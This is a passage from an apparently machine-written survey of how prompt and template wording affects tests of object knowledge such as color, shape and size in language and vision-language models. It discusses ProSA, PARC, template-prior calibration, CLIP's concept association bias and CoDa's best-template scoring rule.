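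Elazar and colleagues found poor consistency in every model they tested, with large differences between relations. Their method makes the test easier by limiting the possible answers. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that the model chooses only among the answers that occur in the data for that relation, much as it chooses among eleven colors in CoDa.

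According to the same work, ParaRel measures consistency only for relations with exactly one correct answer. This limits how far its findings apply to colors, since "red" and "green" are both plausible answers for apples. Even for facts, it is hard to write templates that mean exactly the same thing. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which applies the method to other languages, gives "was born in" and "is originally from" as two templates for one relation, but many people would name a different place for each.

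### Colors, shapes and sizes

The clearest figures for object properties come from the supplement to Alper and colleagues' color and shape tests. The table shows each model's average accuracy, in percent, over the ten templates for each property, and the standard deviation across those templates. The color templates range from "The normal color of a apple is [\*]" to "[\*] apple". OpenCLIP is a larger model of the same kind as CLIP, trained on LAION.

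| Model | Color, 52 words | Color, 15 fruits and vegetables | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 26 ± 13 | 25 ± 8 | 47 ± 8 |
| BERT-large | 28 ± 14 | 27 ± 15 | 51 ± 6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 30 ± 12 | 26 ± 8 | 43 ± 0 |
| CLIP | 67 ± 15 | 70 ± 8 | 69 ± 8 |
| OpenCLIP | 77 ± 12 | 66 ± 17 | 79 ± 8 |
| FLAVA | 52 ± 30 | 47 ± 22 | 68 ± 10 |

On the 52 words, BERT-base's standard deviation across templates is half its average score. BERT-large averages only two points higher than BERT-base, so the choice of template matters far more here than model size. FLAVA varies most, with one standard deviation either side of its average running from 22 to 82 percent. That range covers almost all the scores between a poor text-only model's and CLIP's best.

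Some of these comparisons are more reliable than others. CLIP's average is 41 points above BERT-base's, much more than the spread for either model. But OpenCLIP scores higher than CLIP on the 52 words and lower on the fruits and vegetables, each time by less than one standard deviation, so their ranking could easily depend on the templates. The word lists are also short. With 15 fruits and vegetables, each object counts for almost seven points, so a standard deviation of 8 is roughly one object.

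RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large both average 43 percent on shape, with no measurable spread across templates. Most likely, both models give the same shape for nearly every object, which would be right equally often under any template. If so, a steady score doesn't show whether a model has learned the objects' shapes.

The main comparison by Alper and colleagues reports scores from the best templates. On the 52 words, BERT-base's best score is 35 percent, nine points above its average across templates, and CLIP's best score is at least 13 points above its average. A single new template will probably score closer to the average.

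The large variation that Hagström and Johansson found on Memory Colors and Visual Property Norms affected all eight of their models. They show it only as error bars, without giving the values, but they describe one case in which the templates decide the ranking. On Visual Property Norms, CLIP-BERT may have the best overall score, partly because it reacts less to the wording than other models. A text-only BERT with further training on LXMERT's captions and questions is close behind, and it would have come first without the templates in a question-and-answer format (with "q:" and "a:").

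The test was meant to settle whether training on images helps, and this small change to it reverses the answer. The result is also odd, because the text-only model's training included questions about images.

#### Larger and smaller

A sentence about size can be turned around without changing the fact: if a book is smaller than an elephant, an elephant is larger than a book. Zhang and colleagues tested both directions in ViComTe. They gave a model a template such as "[X] is larger than [Y].", filled in X, and had the model rank the nouns in the dataset as candidates for Y. They then compared the two ends of this ranking with the nouns that really are smaller or larger than X. The scores are the percentage of nouns at the correct end:

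| Model | "Larger" templates | "Smaller" templates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 80.0 | 67.1 | 12.9 |
| BERT-large | 80.9 | 66.1 | 14.8 |
| Oscar-base | 79.5 | 67.7 | 11.8 |
| Oscar-large | 79.4 | 70.7 | 8.7 |
| BERT trained to imitate Oscar | 84.6 | 60.7 | 23.9 |

Every model scores higher with "larger" templates than with "smaller" ones. The BERT that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate Oscar comes first with "larger" and last with "smaller". A researcher who used only one set of templates would therefore have concluded that imitating Oscar either teaches BERT about size or does harm, depending on the set. If we average the two sets, all five models score between about 73 and 75 percent.

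Zhang and colleagues also tried soft prompt tuning, which replaces the words of a template with vectors adjusted on training examples. This raised scores for color, shape and material, but it lowered size scores by around ten points for both directions of comparison, and a gap of 13 to 14 points remained between the two directions. They conclude that the models have a built-in bias toward the "larger" templates.

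Part of the gap may come from the objects themselves. Those in the first slot differ between the two halves of the test, since nothing in the smallest class can be larger than something else, and nothing in the largest class can be smaller. Running both templates on the same objects would separate the effect of the wording from that of the objects.

### Steady averages, changing answers

The opposite problem can also occur, in which the average hardly moves while the answers for single objects change. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, argue that most work on prompt sensitivity misses this because it compares only the scores for whole datasets. An invented case with four objects and four templates shows how:

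| Object | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Carrot | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Lemon | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Spinach | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The accuracy is the same under all four templates, so its standard deviation is zero. Yet the model doesn't get a single object right every time. Zhuo and colleagues therefore take each question separately and compute

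S = Σ |Y(p_i) − Y(p_j)| / (number of pairs of prompts),

where Y(p) is 1 if the answer under prompt p is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the sum runs over all pairs of prompts. Averaging S over the questions gives their sensitivity score. In the invented case, each object has six pairs of templates, and the answers in three of them differ in correctness, so the score is 0.5. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as robust if its score is below 0.1.

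S depends only on whether each answer is correct, so it stays the same if the model changes its answer for bananas from "red" to "purple". ParaRel's consistency measure would count that as a change. Using both measures in a color test would show whether wording moves a model between right and wrong answers or only from one wrong answer to another.

Zhuo and colleagues tested eight language models with 12 prompts on four sets of questions about common sense, science, mathematics and programming. A model's sensitivity to the prompt could vary between sets. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, for example, was robust on the common-sense questions but was the most sensitive model on mathematics. Putting solved examples before the question made answers more stable, and the first example helped most. Tests of object properties are usually zero-shot, meaning they include no solved examples, so they lack this added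 stability.

Jiang and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison for facts, counting how often one template succeeds where another fails. This happened more often when the templates' wording differed more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so researchers can't assume that similarly worded templates will give similar results.

### Newer vision-language models

More recent work tests models that generate answers to questions about images. The questions are about what is in a particular picture, so they don't test general knowledge about objects, but the results do show whether sensitivity to wording disappeared as models improved.

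In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 vision-language models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. One question, with pictures of two animals, was "Which animal has longer fur?" They reworded it as an instruction ("State which animal has longer fur."), more briefly ("Which fur is longer?") and at greater length ("In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur?"). They also changed the meaning, for example by replacing "longer" with "shorter".

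Because guessing is easier on some questions than others, they rescale each score s that is at or above the level expected from guessing:

calibrated s = (s − s_guess) / (1 − s_guess).

A result of 0 is then no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They apply this both to accuracy and to consistency with the original question. When the wording reverses the meaning, a model counts as consistent if its answer changes. Averaged over models and datasets, the results were:

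| Version of the question | Calibrated accuracy | Calibrated consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | – |
| Instruction | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Shorter | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Longer | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| With "not" added | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| With an antonym | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Six of the seven datasets have two possible answers, so we can roughly convert these scores to percentages by treating all seven that way. Calibrated accuracies of 0.49 and 0.42 then correspond to 74.5 and 71 percent correct, a loss of 3.5 points for the longer wording. A calibrated consistency of 0.63 means that 18.5 percent of the answers changed. To produce that net loss, about 11 percent of the answers must have gone from right to wrong and 7.5 percent from wrong to right. The share of answers that changed is therefore about five times the drop in accuracy.

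The antonyms had a far greater effect than the rewordings, but they test something else, because a model should change its answer when "longer" becomes "shorter". These models often gave the same answer to both questions, about two thirds of the time on the NYU-Depth V2 dataset. This resembles the gap between "larger" and "smaller" in ViComTe. If a researcher counts antonym swaps as rewordings, a failure to understand the question will look like sensitivity to phrasing.

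Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, used a much broader mix of prompts, adding 61 instructions to multiple-choice questions about images and videos. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and report that even minor changes in phrasing and structure can shift accuracy by up to 15 percent. When they ran the open models three times on one benchmark, the results had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points, so chance variation between runs explains very little of the shift.

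Many of the 61 instructions in *Promptception* go well beyond rewording, though, so its full range of scores overstates the effect of paraphrasing alone. One instruction tells the model to act as a careless student, which roughly halved the accuracy of the two commercial models. Another states that option A has a 25 percent chance of being correct.

The paper's comparison of a simple baseline instruction with the average over all the instructions is more informative about rankings. The average leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of the scores to remove extreme cases such as the careless student. On MMStar, a single-image benchmark, the open model Molmo beats GPT-4o by 55.9 to 53.5 percent with the baseline instruction, but GPT-4o leads by 55.5 to 53.2 on the average. On another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro leads GPT-4o by almost five points with the baseline, but GPT-4o is slightly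 ahead on the average. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't infer from these figures how sensitive the best models are now.

### How much of the movement comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring methods that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. They ran seven language models on six sets of questions with 12 templates each, and scored the answers in two ways. The first used fixed rules, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the probabilities of the answer options. In the second, another language model read the whole reply and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

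The fixed rules can fail on one of their templates, which asks the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction begins with "I", so the probabilities of the bare letters A, B, C and D at that point are a poor guide to its choice.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across 12 templates when fixed rules scored the answers, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged them, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues report a range of 17 points with the language model as judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. They may have meant 1.7.) On mathematics problems, where the fixed rules recognize equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

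The ranking of models also became more stable, but not equally so everywhere. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models:

| Questions | Fixed rules | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult science questions. A correlation of 0.50 means that the order of the four models still changes considerably between templates. When Hua and colleagues add three stronger commercial models, the correlation rises to 0.90. Adding them makes the test less demanding, because models far apart in ability tend to keep their order whatever the template.

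People also checked a sample of the answers, which removes most doubts about the judge. These checkers gave the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates for 73 percent of the questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that wording has little effect. Better scoring does make the averages steady, but for the other 27 percent of the questions, at least one template changed whether the model was right. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 48 percent.

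Scoring errors probably don't explain much of the change in scores in *Promptception* either, at least for the two models whose outputs were checked by hand. On MMStar, the answers extracted by the program matched a human reader's in 99.7 percent of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3 percent for GPT-4o.

*Flaw or Artifact?* includes no cloze tests, and its conclusion doesn't directly apply to them. For multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues kept the question fixed and varied the instructions and option labels. In a cloze test, the template is the question, so changing it can change what the model has to answer. A color test also always returns one of the eleven colors, so there is no free-form reply for a program to misread.

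Strict scoring can still distort a cloze test, especially when the model chooses from a large vocabulary. In one example from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, BERT-large completes "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" and ranks the expected answer, "dog", third, so the test counts an error. Jiang and colleagues gained 22.7 points on this relation by changing "is a subclass of" to "is a type of". Some of that gain may have come from the new wording calling for the singular. If so, a judge that accepted both forms would have found a smaller difference between the templates.

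Scoring is less likely to explain the gap between "larger" and "smaller" in ViComTe. Both kinds of template use the same list of nouns as possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues score the whole ranking, so no correct answer is lost because of its form.

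## Why does the wording change the answer?

A model can answer two templates differently because they refer to different things, such as bananas in general and one particular banana. A well-informed model should answer these differently. A model can also give different answers when both templates refer to the same thing, because something unrelated to the object pushes the answer toward one color. Only this second case is a measurement error, though both look the same in a table of scores.

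### The template prior

Even when a sentence names no object, a model gives some colors a higher probability than others. This preference is the template prior, and we can separate it from the effect of naming the object:

log p(color | template, object) = log p(color | template) + shift.

The shift is how much naming the object raises or lowers the color's log probability. A zero-shot test scores the sum of this shift and the color's log probability without the object named, although only the shift depends on the object.

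In this invented example, a model completes one template with four candidate colors:

| Object named | White | Yellow | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Banana | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Carrot | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Spinach | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Cauliflower | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

White wins every time, so the model gets only the cauliflower right. For the banana, white's log probability is −0.36 − 0.34 = −0.69, and yellow's is −2.30 + 1.10 = −1.20. Naming the banana makes yellow three times as probable and white less probable, but white started so far ahead that it still wins. To correct for the prior, we subtract its logarithm, which is the same as dividing each row by the first:

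| Object named | White | Yellow | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.71 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carrot | 0.79 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| Spinach | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| Cauliflower | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

After the correction, the answer is yellow for the banana, orange for the carrot and green for the spinach, but it is also yellow for the cauliflower. The correction picks the color whose probability rises by the largest factor when the object is named, which isn't always the most probable color. White's probability began at 0.70, so no object can raise it by a factor of more than 1.43, while yellow's could rise tenfold.

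#### How much of the answer comes from the prior?

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, studied this with the facts in LAMA. They replaced the name in "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]." with a second [MASK] and compared the places BERT-large predicted with its predictions for sentences that named a person. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between the two distributions of predictions was above 0.6. This held for hand-written templates and for two kinds that other researchers had found automatically.

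Cao and colleagues also built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer equally common. The five most common correct answers for each relation cover 7.8 percent of its facts on average, but BERT gave its five most common predictions for 52 percent of them. BERT's accuracy was 16.5 percent on WIKI-UNI, compared with 30.4 percent on LAMA, where a few answers are correct for many of the facts. They conclude that LAMA scores mainly reflect how well a template's prior fits the answers in the dataset.

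In one of their examples, BERT got 11 percent of people's work locations right with "used to work in" and 40 percent with "was born in". The second template is the wrong question, but its prior is much closer to the correct answers, and the higher score is hard to explain in any other way. Similarly, a color template that favors white would have an advantage on Memory Colors, where white is the most common answer.

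Still, the name in the sentence matters more than this conclusion suggests. A model that gave the same answer to every question in a relation could get at most about 1.7 percent of WIKI-UNI right, and BERT got almost ten times as much. The correlations also compare how often each answer comes up over a whole dataset, so they reveal little about single facts. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) compares the rank of the correct answer to each question with and without the subject. The correlation was only 0.26 for LAMA's hand-written templates, but higher for learned prompts.

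#### Correcting for it

Part of the prior comes from the answer words themselves. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 favors words that are common in its training text. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The correlation between how common a topic's name is and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67. We expect "white" and "black" to have a similar advantage over "purple".

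Their correction, contextual calibration, first runs the template with a meaningless input, as in "N/A was born in". For a fixed set of answers, they then divide the model's probabilities by its probabilities for that input, as in the cauliflower example. For open-ended answers, they found that subtracting worked better. With no solved examples in the prompt, the correction raised accuracy on LAMA from 14.0 to 22.7 percent for the smallest GPT-3 model they tried, and from 23.5 to 30.1 percent for the largest.

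Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, arrived at a similar formula from another direction. They asked GPT-3 what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option was "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", which was not among the options, is a much more common word and takes much of the probability. They therefore score each answer y to a question x by

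P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain),

where x_domain is a short piece of text that sets up the kind of answer, usually the end of the prompt. For "The bar closed because", it is just "because". For "Most bananas are", it might be "are".

This helps when a word is rare in every context, as "purple" may be, but it can't help when a word has a competitor only for certain objects. For example, "golden" might take probability from "yellow" when the object is wheat.

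The method had the best or tied-best score on 62.5 to 86.7 percent of the datasets, depending on the size of the model. But on an easy set of science questions, it lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the correct answers there are often stock phrases, which are probable whatever the question. As in the cauliflower example, the prior sometimes favors the correct answer, and correcting for it then removes useful information.

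It is also unclear how to measure a prior. Zhao and colleagues tried several meaningless inputs on a test of news topics. Accuracy was 48.5 percent without correction, 57.3 percent with "abc" as the input, and 66.5 percent with the average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case where "N/A" adds its own bias. In a test of whether one text follows from another, putting "N/A" in both places favors "yes", possibly because the two texts are then identical.

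A color template has only one slot for an object, so this failure can't occur. But "Most [MASK] are [MASK]." could be about people, cars or cats, so the colors a model prefers there reflect whatever usually fills the first slot rather than an average object. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) treats equal probabilities for all answers as the ideal when the subject is missing. That is questionable for colors, because more objects are white than purple.

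The prior also explains only part of the variation between templates. Holtzman and colleagues used 15 templates to ask whether film reviews were positive. For one of the smaller GPT-3 models, correcting for the prior raised average accuracy from 56.1 to 66.2 percent, but also raised the standard deviation across templates from 9.0 to 15.7 points. For the largest model, the average rose from 72.5 to 74.8 percent, and the standard deviation fell only from 15.7 to 14.0 points. Zhao and colleagues used their own correction on the same task and templates and reduced the variation, but their prompts included solved examples, which tests of object properties usually lack.

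### Templates that ask different questions

"Most bananas are [MASK]." describes bananas in general, while "This banana is [MASK]." describes one banana. In the phrase "A [MASK] banana", the adjective only helps the reader pick out which banana the writer means. Paik and colleagues mention earlier work that also put the adjective before the noun, as in "The ____ banana is tasty", and took its correct answers from word pairs in Wikipedia. Reporting bias therefore affected both the prompts and the answers counted as correct.

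The probability that a writer puts a certain color in front of "banana" depends on how common the color is and on how often writers think it worth mentioning:

P(color written | banana) ∝ P(color | banana) × P(writer mentions it | color, banana).

With invented numbers:

| Color | Share of bananas | Chance of a mention | Product | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | 23% |
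| Green | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 63% |
| Brown | 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 14% |

A model that had learned both columns perfectly would rank "green" first in "a [MASK] banana" and "yellow" first in "Most bananas are [MASK]", and both answers would be right. Correcting for the template prior would not change the first answer to "yellow", because the preference for green comes from what people write about bananas in particular.

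A statement about the kind, such as "most bananas are yellow", only partly avoids this problem. People rarely write such sentences, so a model has to infer the answer from others, many of which mention the color because it is unusual. Paik and colleagues found that the color distributions of the language models they tested correlated more strongly with the distributions in text than with human ratings.

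A perfect model should also give different probabilities for kind and instance templates. If 70 percent of bananas are yellow, and we ignore writers' choices about which colors to mention, the model should give "yellow" a probability of about 70 percent in "This banana is [MASK]." After "Most bananas are", the probability should be nearly 100 percent, because no other color makes the sentence true.

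This can give a model that ranks the right color first a worse score than one that ranks the wrong color first. In the earlier four-color example, where the gold share of yellow was 70 percent, a model that gave yellow 100 percent would have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.17. Model A, which wrongly ranked green first, had a better (lower) score of 0.07. The most common color for rulers has a share of only 31 percent, so no single color correctly completes "Most rulers are".

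A model that answers these templates differently isn't at fault. The error arises when researchers score all of them against one gold distribution.

### Templates that suit one model's training text

Two models may have learned the same fact from differently worded sentences. If one model's training text happens to share a template's phrasing, that model scores higher, even if it has learned no more than the other. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, call this prompt preference bias. They describe it with a causal diagram in which the habits of written English influence both a model's training text and the templates that researchers write.

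One study compared BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BART, a model trained to restore damaged text, using at least five wordings with the same meaning for each relation. The ranking of the four models changed with the wording in 97 percent of the relations. Across four ways of saying who owns something, three of the models ranked first at least once and three ranked last at least once.

The name used for the subject affects the answer, as do the words around it. BERT-large gives Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". When Cao and colleagues changed only the subject's name, fewer than 40 percent of predictions stayed the same, on average, in each of the four models. A model may therefore give different properties for "sofa" and "couch" under the same template.

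To show that training text affects scores, they gave several models further training on 99,000 sentences and varied the share that came from the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA. The rest came from WebText, the kind of web text on which GPT-2 had learned. The table shows LAMA accuracy, in percent:

| Model | No further training | No LAMA passages | Only LAMA passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.1 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
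| BERT-large | 39.1 | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 16.9 | 15.2 | 26.8 |
| GPT-2, medium | 22.6 | 22.1 | 33.1 |

The gap between BERT-large and the medium GPT-2 shrank from 16.5 to 9.4 points when both had trained on the LAMA passages. But those passages contain the facts as well as the phrasing, so GPT-2 could have improved by learning facts such as where people were born. BERT-large's six-point drop after training on web text is slightly better evidence that phrasing matters. The amount of web text was so small that it seems unlikely to have erased many facts. It plausibly changed the phrasing that BERT expects instead, though the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

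Hagström and Johansson faced the same ambiguity when BERT's scores on object properties improved greatly after further training on the text of image captions and questions. They suggest that the model may have become more attuned to the task, in which case the template fits the model better. They also suggest that such text may have less reporting bias, in which case the model has learned more about objects.

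A mismatch in phrasing is a measurement error, because the question stays the same. Cao and colleagues reduce it by averaging the results equally over several wordings and several names for each subject. They tested this by ranking eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common ranking appeared in 5.5 percent of the runs with a random wording and name each time, and in 68.5 percent with averaging.

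However, a stable ranking can still be wrong. If all the templates are worded like image captions, the average will consistently favor models trained on captions.

### Number, articles and the final period

Small grammatical details can favor or rule out a color, whatever the object is. In "a [MASK] carrot", for example, the correct color is "orange", but the article "a" doesn't fit it. Of the eleven basic color words, only "orange" begins with a vowel and needs "an", so a model that has learned English grammar should lower its probability. Since the same penalty applies to every object, correcting for the template prior should remove most of it.

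Grammatical number causes a different problem. "Most [object] are" needs a plural noun, so it works for "bananas" but not for "spinach". Changing "are" to "is" fixes the grammar but slightly changes the template. Correcting for the prior doesn't help, because the mistake affects only some of the objects.

In a masked model's input, the final period marks the end of the sentence right after the blank. Without it, the color could be the start of a longer phrase, such as "green when they arrive". In a decoder, the period adds its own term to the score, which can change which color scores best, as the apple example showed.

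None of these details changes how a person would understand the question, so their effects are measurement errors. The exception is when switching between singular and plural also turns a statement about bananas in general into one about a particular banana.

#### What happens inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an account of why such minor changes have any effect. At each layer, a language model represents the prompt so far as a vector h, its hidden state. Liu and Chu treat the log probability of the correct next token as a function of h. If two prompts with the same meaning produce the vectors h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line near h₀, gives

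log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ ∇ log p(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The gradient ∇ log p says how strongly the answer depends on each number in the vector. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of the difference is then at most about

‖∇ log p(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Two equivalent prompts are certain to get nearly the same answer only if the distance between them inside the model, multiplied by the gradient, is small. Liu and Chu measured this product in eleven models of up to about four billion parameters, using the 12 templates from *ProSA*. In Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient fell too little to offset this, so the upper limit on the difference between the answers rose. By contrast, an image classifier they trained brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

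That contrast is less clear than it looks. The image network's vectors were scaled to length one before their distances were measured, so they could be at most 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that the language model's vectors were not scaled this way, so some of the growth may come from the vectors getting longer. A straight-line approximation is also least reliable when the distance is large. A high upper limit allows the answers to differ but doesn't mean that they do, since the two vectors could differ in ways that don't affect the answer.

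Two other results support this account. Within each model family, models with a higher limit were also more sensitive by *ProSA*'s measure. Sensitivity also fell when Liu and Chu made the two vectors equal at one layer, though this is largely expected because the later layers then start from the same vector.

In their comparison of different changes, typing errors moved one model's hidden state most, followed by changes to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, while replacing words with synonyms moved it least. A typing error can change how the tokenizer splits a word, while a synonym leaves most tokens unchanged. But these paraphrases replaced at most three words, so a thorough rewording could have a larger effect.

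Liu and Chu also divided the variation in the correct token's score into a part due to the template and a part due to the question. The template accounted for the larger part in nine of the eleven models. This division resembles the split between the template prior and the shift. The result doesn't mean that the template usually decides the answer, because a template that raises all the candidates' scores equally leaves their order the same.

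### When CLIP's caption leaves something out

CLIP can make another kind of error when choosing among several captions for an image. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed CLIP a picture of a lemon next to an eggplant and had it complete "In this picture, the color of the lemon is [mask]" with one of five colors. CLIP chose purple for the lemon and yellow for the eggplant.

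When a picture shows a lemon and an eggplant, CLIP can give a higher score to a caption that calls the lemon purple than to one that calls it yellow. Researchers call this concept association bias and explain it by proposing that CLIP treats both the image and the caption as unordered collections of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and, because lemons are usually yellow, for much of the yellow in the picture. Adding "yellow" therefore contributes little, while adding "purple" partly accounts for the eggplant, which the caption doesn't mention. The caption with "purple" gets the higher score because it covers more of the picture.

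To test this, they made 494 images, each combining two of 13 fruits and vegetables. The table shows results, in percent, for three vision-language models, CLIP, BLIP-2 and OFA. They tested BLIP-2 in three ways: by comparing separate vectors for the caption and the image, as CLIP does; by matching the caption and image in layers that process them together; and by generating the caption. OFA learned only by predicting text one token at a time.

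| Model | One object: correct color | Two objects: correct color | Two objects: the other object's color |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.9 | 1.1 | 93.2 |
| BLIP-2, separate vectors | 84.4 | 13.8 | 84.0 |
| BLIP-2, joint matching | 92.5 | 33.0 | 62.7 |
| BLIP-2, generating | 77.5 | 35.9 | 55.8 |
| OFA | 87.9 | 85.5 | 7.8 |

With two objects, CLIP scores far below the 20 percent expected from guessing, so its error is systematic. BLIP-2 makes the same error most often when it compares separate vectors for the image and caption, and less often when it processes them together or generates the caption, so how researchers obtain an answer affects the result here too.

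Yamada and colleagues then repeated the test with fruits and vegetables in unnatural colors, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. CLIP chose the correct color 43.6 percent of the time and the other object's color 51.7 percent. Its strong preference for the wrong color almost disappeared. This fits their explanation, because the word "lemon" doesn't account for red.

CLIP's wrong answer about the lemon is therefore a measurement error, but also evidence that CLIP associates eggplants with purple, because without that association "purple" could not stand in for the missing eggplant.

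Rewording the template doesn't remove CLIP's bias toward choosing the other object's color. The bias remained with "The color of [color] is [object]" and even with "The color of [object] is not [color]". Adding layers that combine the text and image, and training them on questions about pictures, made CLIP much less likely to choose the other object's color. But when the objects had unnatural colors, the new model mostly chose a color that neither object had. It seems to have learned which colors are typical rather than how to match each color in the picture to its object.

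The bias matters when researchers match captions to ordinary photographs, which often contain several objects. In one photograph, CLIP labeled a banana black because the picture also contained black-and-white portraits. Yamada and colleagues checked by hand 100 errors from a set of color questions about photographs, and about half came from this bias. It doesn't directly affect CoDa's test of CLIP, in which a probe reads the vector for "A photo of a banana." and there is no picture.

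CLIP also has a preference among colors that doesn't depend on the template. *Color in Visual-Language Models* reports that CLIP rarely answers white, gray or black if another color is present. The researchers showed it a colored shape on a colored background and compared three captions. The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP chose the color of the shape:

| Caption | Red, blue or similar shape and background | White, gray or black shape on another color |
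|---|---|---|
| Color word alone | 20.4 | 0.2 |
| "The color of the object is ..." | 83.4 | 0.2 |
| "The color of the background is ..." | 18.6 | 0.0 |

In the first column, CLIP usually names the color of whichever part the caption mentions, as it should. In the second, it almost always names the background color. A researcher who tested only gray shapes would conclude that CLIP ignores the caption, but without any gray shapes they would miss its preference for the background.

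## Does the best template for each object show what the model knows?

The CoDa scores of text-only models come from a template chosen separately for each object. Paik and colleagues ran every model on ten cloze templates, compared the ten color rankings with the object's gold distribution, and kept the template with the highest Kendall's tau. For bananas they might keep "Most bananas are [MASK]." and for spinach a singular template. They took all four measures for the object from that template, then averaged over the objects in each group. They chose templates this way because any hand-written template is imperfect and they wanted to give the models "ample opportunity to succeed".

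### The case for a generous rule

A wrong answer under one wording is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a fact. Changing one preposition shifted BERT's accuracy on players' positions by 23 points, but what BERT has learned about sport is unlikely to depend on whether the prompt uses "in" or "at".

There are also reasons to choose the template separately for each object. A model may have learned that bananas are yellow from one kind of sentence and that carrots are orange from another. Jiang and colleagues make this argument for querying a model with several prompts. A simpler reason is that a plural template is ungrammatical with "spinach", so using it for all 521 objects would lower a model's score because of a mistake in the question.

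The best evidence that wording can hide knowledge comes from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026). They trained two language models with about a billion parameters each, one on English text and the other on the same text translated into Spanish and back, so the training texts gave the same facts in different words. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first model scored 72.3 percent and the second 70.0 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a short text continues, they scored 44.5 and 40.1 percent.

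Janeiro and colleagues then wrote up to five paraphrases of every answer option and scored each option by its most probable wording. The two models now got 70.4 and 70.3 percent on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag they got 41.5 and 42.7 percent, which reversed the original gap. Most of the original difference therefore seems to have come from how familiar the benchmark's wording was to each model.

They use the maximum over wordings to find out "whether the model knows the fact in any form". An average would also measure whether the model can handle every phrasing, which is a different ability. The same reasoning would support CoDa's rule, because a model that ranks the colors of a banana correctly under one sensible template must have some information about them.

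### The gold answer does the choosing

It could have come from the researcher. To find the template with the highest tau, Paik and colleagues have to compare each ranking with the correct one. An invented case shows what can happen. Suppose a model ignores the object and always says yellow under one template, green under another and red under a third:

| Object | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Result with the best template |
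|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Yellow | Green | Red | Right |
| Spinach | Yellow | Green | Red | Right |
| Tomato | Yellow | Green | Red | Right |

Each template is right for one object in three, but the model gets a perfect score if the researcher picks the best template for each object. With eight more templates, one for each remaining color, it would name the top color of every object in CoDa without having learned anything about the objects. This example is somewhat realistic, because real templates also have a prior that favors certain answers whatever the object is.

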